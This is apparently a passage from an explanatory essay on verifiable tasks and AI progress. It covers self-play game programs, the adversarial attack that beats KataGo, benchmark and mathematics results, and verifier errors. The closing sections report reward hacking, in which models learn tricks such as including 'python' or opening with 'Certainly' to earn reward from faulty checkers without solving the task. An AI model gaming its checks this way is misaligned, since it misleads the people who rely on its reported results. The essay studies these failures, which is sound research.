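Hidden information can also make self-play cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that plays rock too often will learn to play paper against itself, then scissors, then rock again. The stable solution is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose at random, giving each move a one-third chance.

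Distance from an equilibrium also gives "unexploitable" a precise meaning. A strategy's exploitability is the average amount that the best possible opponent wins from it, beyond what that opponent would win against perfect play. An unexploitable strategy has an exploitability of zero. If a rock-paper-scissors program plays rock 40 per cent of the time and the other two moves 30 per cent each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40 per cent of the games and loses 30 per cent. If a win earns one point and a loss forfeits one, the program's exploitability is 0.1 points per game.

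Libratus used counterfactual regret minimisation to approach an equilibrium. After each practice hand, the program computed how much more each other action would have earned and added the difference to that action's running total, called regret. It then favoured the actions with the most regret. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of all the strategies used this way approaches an equilibrium. Libratus also recalculated its strategy during play, and each night of the match it filled gaps its opponents had found that day.

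In 2015 the Alberta group used the method to build Cepheus, a program that plays a simpler two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes. Cepheus is one of the few programs that are both superhuman and, for practical purposes, unexploitable. The best possible opponent would win only about a thousandth of the minimum full bet per hand from it, too little to detect in a lifetime of play.

### Many players and long games

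With three or more players, playing an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player from losing. Each player may follow a strategy from a different equilibrium, and two players can hurt a third without meaning to. Pluribus still learned through self-play, but without that guarantee. During a hand, it searched a few moves ahead and allowed for each opponent continuing in one of several styles, such as folding more or raising more. The evidence that it plays well is its result against professionals, since there is no mathematical proof.

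In a long game, a win or loss is a weaker training signal because it gives little information about which decisions mattered. OpenAI Five made around 20,000 decisions for each hero in a typical game of Dota 2, so OpenAI added smaller rewards for events such as collecting gold or destroying a tower. People chose these events and how much each was worth. The reward therefore depended partly on human judgement, whereas in Go the rules alone had determined it.

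Human games served a similar purpose for AlphaStar by giving it workable plans to start from. DeepMind then trained it in a league instead of through ordinary self-play. Some players in the league were trained only to find weaknesses in the main players, which then practised against these opponents.

### Stratego, which resisted until 2025

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. An opponent's pieces can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways, compared with the 1,326 different hands an opponent can hold in two-player Texas hold'em poker. The strongest poker programs track every possible hand, so their methods don't work for Stratego, which has too many arrangements to track.

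DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego from scratch by self-play, without searching ahead. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder et al., 2022) reports that it reached human expert level. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it ranked third on Gravon and beat other Stratego programs in nearly every match. The project took dozens of researchers and millions of dollars, but the best human players were still better.

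Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, describe Ataraxos, which overtook them at a training cost of a few thousand dollars. Three of its methods address the hidden pieces:

1. Damping: early in training, a penalty keeps the program's play close to random, and each update is large. Both shrink together as training goes on, which prevents the circling that rock-paper-scissors illustrates.
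2. Belief: a second network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. It can learn this from self-play because the computer knows where every piece really is.
3. Search: before each move, the program draws possible arrangements from the belief network, plays each candidate move forward under them, and shifts its choice towards the moves that did best.

Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks and won once. He had time to prepare between games, earned extra money for each win and knew the program would not adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

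Ataraxos used about 1/30 as many self-play games as DeepNash, at 1/500 of the computing cost. DeepMind already had a perfect simulator and could have played billions more games of Stratego, but it lacked a method that could learn enough from them.

The same approach produced the first superhuman program for Barrage Stratego, a shorter version of the game. It also beat the best previous programs at dou dizhu, a Chinese card game, but that does not show that it plays better than the best people.

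A smaller project suggests that the computing power needed for such results is falling. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for an online strategy game in which much of the map is hidden. Training took seven days on four graphics processors, and the reward depended only on whether the program won or lost. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and ranked first in all ten weekly standings while it was on the public ladder.

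### How amateurs beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own side of each game, and could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

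The first adversary exploited a loophole in how games end by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and lose on points. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained another adversary, which found a deeper weakness. This adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's network usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

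This adversary won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo was playing well above the level of the best humans. It still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. Yet the adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs.

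People can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned how by studying the adversary's games. The Asia Business Daily's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* reports that he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. According to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*, he played in the corners as a distraction while he completed his encirclement, and he thought a human opponent would have spotted it easily. Wang and colleagues report that he even won after giving a KataGo bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would expect to beat anyone.

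The rules correctly identified the winner of every practice game, so the verifier did not cause the failure. The likely cause is that copies of KataGo rarely build such rings against each other, so training rarely corrected the network's mistake about them. Self-play supplies unlimited games, but only of the kinds that the program and its copies tend to play.

#### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of practice games from positions with these rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training against the repaired program it won 47 per cent of its games with a variation on the same trick.

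In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and also tried two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. The table adds a result from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR AI, the research organisation behind the work.

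| Defence | Positions searched per move | Win rate of an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 version) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | 65,536 | 27% |
| More such practice (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

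All the attacks in the table use rings. People can easily handle the variations once they understand the idea, but training KataGo against one shape of ring only partly protected it against others. Another attacker found a new weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and lets a dead group come back to life.

The defences did make attacks harder. An attacker trained from an early starting point beat the nine-round defender in 81 per cent of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing. Over their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. They suggest that faster ways of finding attacks, or training methods like those used for AlphaStar's league and DeepNash, might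 eventually close the gap.

KataGo's training has continued since then, so these win rates may not apply to the version that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, faced in July 2026. Shin had said beforehand that beating AI in an even game was "currently impossible". He won the match 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, which gave him two extra stones at the start of each game. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* describes him winning the last game with ordinary good Go, by securing territory and avoiding complicated fights.

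In that game, a computer estimated that the two-stone handicap was worth 18.5 points, and Shin won by 11.5. By this measure, KataGo outplayed him by about seven points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought he might need six stones. Shin was not confident that he could win consistently with two.

KataGo was superhuman but very exploitable. The best human player needs a head start against it in ordinary play, yet in 2022 a strong amateur using a special trick could give it a head start of nine stones and still win. Thousands of people had played against KataGo or studied with it for years before a program trained to beat it revealed this weakness, so Niemeijer's single win in 20 games is only weak evidence that Ataraxos has no similar one.

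### NetHack and bridge

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that a computer can simulate quickly and restart at will. Each game generates a new dungeon, death is permanent, and winning can take tens of thousands of turns. Players must also know many odd facts, such as which monsters are safe to eat. In a 2021 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, no program finished the game, and hand-written bots beat those that learned to play. Most games ended long before a win, so winning provided almost no training signal. The game's point score was a poor substitute, because a cautious player can collect points without getting much closer to winning.

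Since that competition in 2021, language models have become much better at using the kind of written knowledge that NetHack requires. The results show that a fast simulator was not enough at the time, but they don't establish that the game is still out of reach in 2026.

In bridge, two pairs of partners bid for a contract and then play the cards. In 2022 NooK, a program from the French company NukkAI, outscored eight world champions in 67 of 80 sets of deals. The match covered only the play of the cards by the side that had won the contract. It left out the bidding, in which partners describe their hands to each other through a limited set of legal calls.

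Bidding creates a problem for self-play because two copies of a program can invent a private code that works perfectly between them but means nothing to a human partner. The rules also require players to explain their system to opponents. A program could therefore win many games with its own copy and still be a terrible partner for anyone else, since the score, though undisputed, measures how well the pair plays together.

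### What games can predict about other tasks

When a fast, exact simulator exists and the goal is to beat human performance on average, learning systems have usually succeeded eventually, even where hidden information or long games defeated earlier methods. This record strongly supports predicting similar success, but only for tasks that meet both conditions. Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to extend to many strategic decisions outside games, but only where people can build "fast, accurate simulators".

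Stratego had a perfect simulator all the years that programs failed to beat its best players, and more games would probably not have helped DeepNash much. A forecast for a task outside games therefore has to allow time for someone to invent the right method, and having a simulator does not show how long that will take.

The list of successes also overstates how often the approach works. Researchers choose games that suit their methods, and a victory over a world champion gets far more attention than an abandoned project, so eight famous systems are not enough to estimate what share of attempts succeeded.

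The KataGo result matters more for tasks where a program can't have its output checked before acting on it. A Go program discovers a mistake only after playing it, so a blind spot can lose it the game. A program that writes mathematical proofs can submit each one to a checker first, so a blind spot only leaves a problem unsolved. A system that defends a computer network is more like KataGo, because attackers can look for the one situation its training missed, and a high average success rate won't protect it when they find it.

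## Benchmarks, mathematics and programming as tests of the claim

In July 2025, Wei predicted that AI would solve any solvable problem with all five of his properties "in the next few years". That period hasn't ended, but there is now more than a year of results to compare with the forecast. Wei also noted, as evidence, that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has already solved them. Since then, models have overtaken several benchmarks designed to be hard for them and have moved on to mathematical problems that no person had solved.

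### How fast hard benchmarks fell

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Each has an answer that a program can check, and the hardest group, Tier 4, is close to research level. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved 13 per cent in one run and 17 per cent over two runs combined. In 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98 per cent.

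The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026. But the errors can't explain the early scores. Even if 42 per cent of the Tier 4 answers had been wrong, a perfect model would have scored 58 per cent rather than 5.

Another worry is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems then in use, along with their solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of the withheld ones, so there is no sign that access helped that model, though this isn't direct evidence about Astra.

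Programming benchmarks followed a similar course. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix real bugs in open-source software, and the software's tests check each fix. OpenAI reported a best score of 33 per cent when it released the benchmark in August 2024. Anthropic reported 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, although many of the hardest tasks turned out to have faulty tests.

### ARC-AGI-3: games nobody can practise in advance

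FrontierMath's problems are secret, but a developer can prepare a model for them by training it on any amount of other mathematics. ARC-AGI-3 leaves less room for preparation. Its tasks are small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. A developer can train a model on the public games and on similar invented ones, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, scores models on unpublished games. A high score therefore depends on transfer, which means improvement on tasks outside the training data.

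People can solve all the games. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent. In September Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software around a model that controls which tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests. The model was the same in both tests, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The Standard harness treats every company's models alike and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

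With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, so it did not win through brute trial and error. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and calculated the median for each level from those who finished it. It had expected that models would still need more exploration than people, even once they could win.

In a separate test, Astra could also run code, and it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze game with guards and patrols, which it had never seen before, it built a simulator. It began with a program that found routes, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. Another program compared the simulator's predictions with what happened in the game.

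This supports the claim in a way its proponents did not emphasise. Astra had not practised these games, so it must have used skills it learned elsewhere. But the games are still well suited to computers. ARC Prize describes their mechanics and goals as deterministic and closed-ended, unlike much of the real world.

### AlphaEvolve: searching for one good answer

FrontierMath answers are either right or wrong, so the benchmark lacks Wei's fifth property, continuous reward. His own example fits the forecast better. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs by guessing and checking. For the problem of fitting 11 unit hexagons into the smallest possible outer hexagon, the loop works roughly like this:

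1. Start: a person supplies a simple program that arranges the hexagons, and a scoring program that rejects overlaps and measures the outer hexagon.
2. Propose: a language model reads some of the best programs so far, with their scores, and suggests changes to the code.
3. Score: a computer runs the changed program and scores the packing it produces.
4. Keep: the system stores the programs that score well, along with some that work differently, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.
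5. Repeat: the stored programs go into the next round of proposals.

The best previously known packing had an outer hexagon with sides of length 3.943. AlphaEvolve found one with sides of 3.931, which reduced the outer area from 15.55 to 15.45 times that of a unit hexagon. A program can quickly confirm this small improvement.

AlphaEvolve's loop improves the stored programs without changing the language model's parameters. It therefore needs a verifier and many attempts, but it doesn't depend on the argument's second premise, that the model learns from rewards on those attempts.

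In most machine learning, fitting a single problem this closely would be a fault called overfitting. A model that has memorised the answers to one exam may fail the next, so researchers test it on questions kept out of training. Wei argues that science can be different, because an unsolved problem may be valuable enough that solving it is the whole aim. Someone who needs to pack 11 hexagons can check the packing directly and does not need the same program to pack 13. However, every new problem needs its own search and scoring program.

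Whether AlphaEvolve solved the hexagon problem depends on what "solved" means. If it means beating the best human result, AlphaEvolve had done that before Wei made his forecast, and the scoring program can confirm that 3.931 is better than 3.943. If it means finding the smallest hexagon, somebody has to prove that no smaller one will do. The scoring program can't rule out 3.930, and it can't check such a proof.

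### Sixty-eight open problems chosen in advance

Most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program can measure. For example, in 1931 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed a problem about sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. The set 3, 5, 6, 7 also works, and its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. A computer can check any one set, but checking sets one at a time can't prove the conjecture for all of them.

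AI companies had already announced solutions to several of Erdős's problems, but the announcements were hard to interpret. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the problems, replied that the model had found solutions in existing papers. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results that its system had generated, with Lean proofs. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that the company also tried other major problems without success and did not say how many.

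The mathematician Terence Tao summed up the difficulty in a 2026 lecture: "Successes are announced and failures are not." *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes him and responds with a list of problems fixed in advance. Bloom picked the problems he thought most interesting and difficult from 652 open ones on his website. A solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. The list contains 68 conjectures, and a model must prove or disprove each one in Lean. The checker accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly the listed statement without extra assumptions.

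Five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of 300 dollars and 72 hours. Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. It solved five of the 68 at least once:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets with distinct subset sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
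| Colouring nearly two-colourable infinite graphs | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Prime factors of sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Trees contained in dense graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Growth rates for graphs that avoid a pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The first row is Erdős's problem from 1931. He expected the largest number in the set to always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that it can be an arbitrarily small fraction if the set is big enough.

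These attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 172 failures would be unlikely unless that chance were below about 2 per cent.

A newer model did better. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them by an unreleased OpenAI model. Epoch counts solutions from anyone, with any budget, so its total isn't comparable with Astra's two.

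Astra's scores also count against the word "proportional" in Wei's law. Astra solved 97.6 per cent of Tier 4 but 3 per cent of the Erdős conjectures in the fixed-budget run, although Lean checks a proof at least as reliably as an answer key checks a number. The ease of a task must therefore depend heavily on something besides how well a computer can verify it. Lean could account for part of the difference, since a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it formally because Lean's library lacks a result that the argument uses. But much of the difference is probably due to the Erdős conjectures being harder.

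### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes them as a broad range of new mathematical results. The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

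That gives published results on about 9 per cent of the problems. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 and special cases for another 27 per cent, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Full solutions would therefore cover about 6 per cent of the problems attempted. The model may have solved others, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

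About 42 per cent of the main results (roughly 156) came with a complete Lean proof. People have to check the others by reading the argument. Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician must confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about OpenAI's August results. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the new batch.

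The first errors came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also corrected or clarified 14 more. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some to contain errors that may be serious. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says he worries mainly about the proofs without a Lean version and wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model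 failed to solve.

Outsiders have examined some of the biggest claims from that autumn more closely than others:

- Navier–Stokes: in September OpenAI announced a solution to a prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof differs from the argument in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean version solves the problem.
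- Yang–Mills: in October OpenAI claimed to have proved that a theory physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces is mathematically sound. Five physicists, whom OpenAI had chosen to assess the proof, accepted it on 10 November. They checked that the Lean version matched the problem but didn't claim to understand fully the 1,147-page written proof. The second half of this prize problem, the mass gap, is still open.
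- Hodge conjecture: the October manuscripts included a proof of a special case. It was still unchecked in late November, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article.
- Exponential Time Hypothesis: OpenAI claimed in October to have disproved this widely held assumption about how long some quick-to-check problems take to solve. It released the argument for experts to study. A disproof would mean that faster methods exist than most computer scientists believed, but it wouldn't make P equal NP.
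- Riemann hypothesis: in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the help of AI. 72news.ru says that researchers have verified it, but a brief second-hand report is thin support for a claim of this size.

The Yang–Mills proof also suggests that the first open problems AI solves are likely to be ones for which people have already found a workable approach. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, says that Tadeusz Balaban had developed a workable but very complicated approach in the 1980s. Witten thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable start on the mass gap and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If he is right, the AI did an enormous amount of careful work using an approach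 that a person had found.

### Are benchmarks a fair sample of tasks?

Researchers choose benchmarks that are easy to mark, so even a long list of benchmarks that AI has solved is little evidence about tasks that are hard to check. Wei himself writes that a benchmark without his first four properties would struggle to become popular. If AI were improving equally fast at everything, including tasks that no program can check, researchers would still publish rising scores mostly for checkable tasks, because those have reliable scores. The benchmark record would look much as it does now, so it can't establish that verifiability makes AI improve faster.

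Benchmark designers also favour tasks that models have some prospect of doing. Reversing SHA-256 would make a perfectly objective benchmark, but every model would score zero, so there would be little point in running it. When models master a test, people replace it. ARC Prize has released three generations of its benchmark, and OpenAI moved on to open problems after its models saturated its existing mathematics tests. Models therefore master so many benchmarks partly because of how people choose them. Bloom's list is better evidence in this respect, because he set no upper limit on difficulty.

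The rise in scores could also have several causes. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in its pretraining (the text prediction that comes before RL), its reinforcement learning and the amount of computing it uses to answer. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 at its low reasoning setting and 62.7 per cent at the maximum. With the second harness, it scored 98.6 per cent at the maximum setting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how harness settings also affected an earlier model's score. Epoch's FrontierMath scores for some older OpenAI models differed from OpenAI's own, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing or a different selection of problems.

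Some of the progress on checkable tasks may also come from the money and effort that developers put into raising public scores. A company that wants a high score on a famous benchmark can collect similar problems, hire experts and tune its software for that kind of task. Separating this from the effect of the verifier would take an experiment in which developers put equal effort into tasks that are similar in difficulty but differ in how easily a program can check them.

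In a project called First Proof, four AI systems attempted ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but never published. The systems answered in ordinary prose, and expert referees marked the proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom report that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. AI can evidently solve some problems whose answers are marked by people rather than by a program. But the problems were still mathematical, so skills from training on mathematics that a program can check could have carried over.

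### The defenders' reply

Defenders of Wei's law can accept all this about selection and reply that it doesn't count against the law. The law predicts rapid progress on tasks that are easy to check, and that progress has happened. It doesn't predict progress on novels or diets, so the lack of benchmarks for them is no objection.

This is a fair defence of the prediction that AI would improve quickly on checkable tasks. The best model in July 2025 solved about 5 per cent of Tier 4, and few people could have been sure then that another model would solve nearly all of it within 14 months. But the reply doesn't establish that verifiability caused the progress, or that AI will improve more slowly on other tasks. Both claims need evidence from tasks that are hard to check.

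Wei's forecast about all solvable problems with his five properties is still undecided, partly because nobody has listed the problems it covers. The closest things to such a list are two collections of open problems whose proposed solutions a program can test, HorizonMath (101 problems) and Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems (50 problems). Not all of these have a continuous reward, but a forecaster could select those that do and set a deadline. Even then, it would be hard to show that the forecast had failed, because Epoch estimates that between 10 and 40 per cent of its problems are unsolvable in the form it requires. A problem still open in 2028 might therefore be one that Wei's forecast never covered.

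## When the verifier accepts wrong answers

The argument's fourth premise is that the verifier measures what people want. Most verifiers are less exact than a sudoku checker, and reinforcement learning trains a model to score higher whether or not the score is right.

Suppose the answer to a mathematics question is 1/2. A verifier can go wrong in three ways:

- False rejection: a right answer earns nothing. For example, a program that compares text character by character rejects 0.5.
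- False acceptance: a wrong answer earns a reward. A program that looks for "1/2" anywhere in the output accepts a list of twenty guesses that happens to include it.
- Wrong target: the check works, but it tests something other than what people want. The final answer is 1/2 and the program confirms it, but the teacher wanted a valid argument and the model made two mistakes that cancelled out.

False rejections are common even in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. One of them, by Xin, tested four configurations of widely used checkers on correct answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms. The configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of these answers. False acceptances, which reward bad work, are more dangerous than false rejections, which slow learning by withholding rewards from good work.

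### Why a small error rate can be a large problem

Suppose 1 per cent of a model's attempts at a hard task are right, and the verifier accepts all of these plus 2 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the model is rewarded for the 100 right ones and for 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only about a third of the 298 rewarded attempts are right.

The same verifier would work well on an easier task. If half the attempts were right, 98 per cent of the rewarded ones would be right. Hard tasks produce many more wrong attempts for each right one, so the verifier has more chances to accept a wrong answer. This is a problem for the strong conclusion, because the tasks AI has yet to solve mostly have low pass rates.

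The effect of the 198 mistakes on training depends on whether they have anything in common. If they are scattered at random, each kind of wrong attempt earns a reward 2 per cent of the time and a right attempt always earns one, so training still favours right attempts.

Now suppose all 198 use the same trick, which always fools the verifier. Suppose also that the model tries a genuine method in 2 per cent of its attempts, and that this method works half the time. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the share of each approach by e^(η × its average reward), where η is a small step size, and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. The results look like this as training goes on:

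| Average reward | Attempts that are really right |
|---|---|
| 3% | 1.0% |
| 17% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 3.4% |
| 88% | 2.2% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

At first the genuine method becomes more common, because its average reward of 0.5 is far above the overall average of 0.03. Once the trick has raised the overall average past 0.5, the genuine method earns less than average, so training makes it rarer. More training therefore improves the model at first and later makes it worse, while the average reward rises throughout. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning reward without accomplishing what the reward was meant to measure.

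### Measured curves

The same rise and fall appears in experiments. Having people score every answer during a long training run would be slow and expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large "gold" neural network in place of human judgement. The researchers trained smaller proxy networks to predict which answers the gold network would score higher. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and scored them with both networks.

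One way to optimise is to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. With this method, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score is 0.75 at d = 1, peaks at 1 when d = 2, and is back to 0 at d = 4. The proxy score kept rising, eventually roughly in proportion to d.

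Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with newer models and found that optimisation behaves much like picking the best of many random draws using noisy comparisons. This helps explain the curve, because the top-scoring answer among thousands scores highest partly because it is good and partly because its score contains a large error in its favour. Larger proxies and more training data reduce the problem, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes, but don't remove it.

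In reinforcement learning experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, Agrawal, Liu and Huang rewarded a small model using a neural network that grades reasoning steps. The model's accuracy on the school mathematics set GSM8K fell from 71.1 to 31.2 per cent as its reward rose. Verifiers that are ordinary programs can also accept wrong answers. Helff and colleagues gave models labelled examples and asked for a general rule that explained the labels. The checker tested only whether the labels came out right, and models learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule. From about step 250 of training, the reward rose without a matching improvement in the rules.

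### Errors that do little harm

A model can still learn well from a verifier that makes many mistakes. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems and reversed the test results for a randomly chosen share of the groups of attempts. Without this noise, the model's average score on held-out problems was 0.890. Reversing up to 20 per cent of groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30 per cent lowered it by about two, although the true losses could be several points given the uncertainty. Reversing 40 per cent lowered the score substantially.

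The arithmetic of GRPO explains much of this. Reversing every result in a group changes the sign of every advantage, so if this happens with probability p, the average update is 1 − 2p times its normal size. At 20 per cent noise, the average update keeps its direction and 60 per cent of its size.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses random errors more generally, using the quantity

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

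If J is positive, the model learns, though more slowly. If J is zero, it learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets worse. The verifier in the worked example has a J of 0.98, which looks nearly perfect. But the analysis assumes errors are random, so it doesn't cover a trick a model can learn to repeat.

Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues tested such tricks directly. When the verifier wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", the trained model got 0.6 per cent of answers right, compared with 85.6 per cent when the verifier made no errors. When the verifier accepted answers opening with "Certainly", the model stalled at 64.3 per cent. A trick that worked only half the time had no such effect, because it earned no more reward than solving the problem.

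Wei's fourth property, low noise, therefore has to mean more than a low error rate on ordinary answers. Training moves the model towards whatever answers the verifier accepts, including kinds that were rare or absent when the developer measured the error rate. Plesner and colleagues also tried using language models as judges to predict whether the tests would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 when a computer ran the tests. They trained with each judge only once.

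A rising benchmark score doesn't prove that the verifier was accurate, either. Shao and colleagues, also in Gupta and Joshi's review, trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse with random rewards. The Qwen model may have been trained on the benchmark, since it could complete many of the problems when given the first 60 per cent of their text, but researchers still disagree about what caused the gain.

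### Tests for software

Verifiers matter most commercially in programming, where tests fail in all three ways. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems that engineers had already screened for bad tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of the 138.

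Many of the tests required details missing from the problem description. In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation. A programmer could fix the bug without writing a function of that name, but the tests would crash. In another, the description covers one bug, but the tests check fixes for three.

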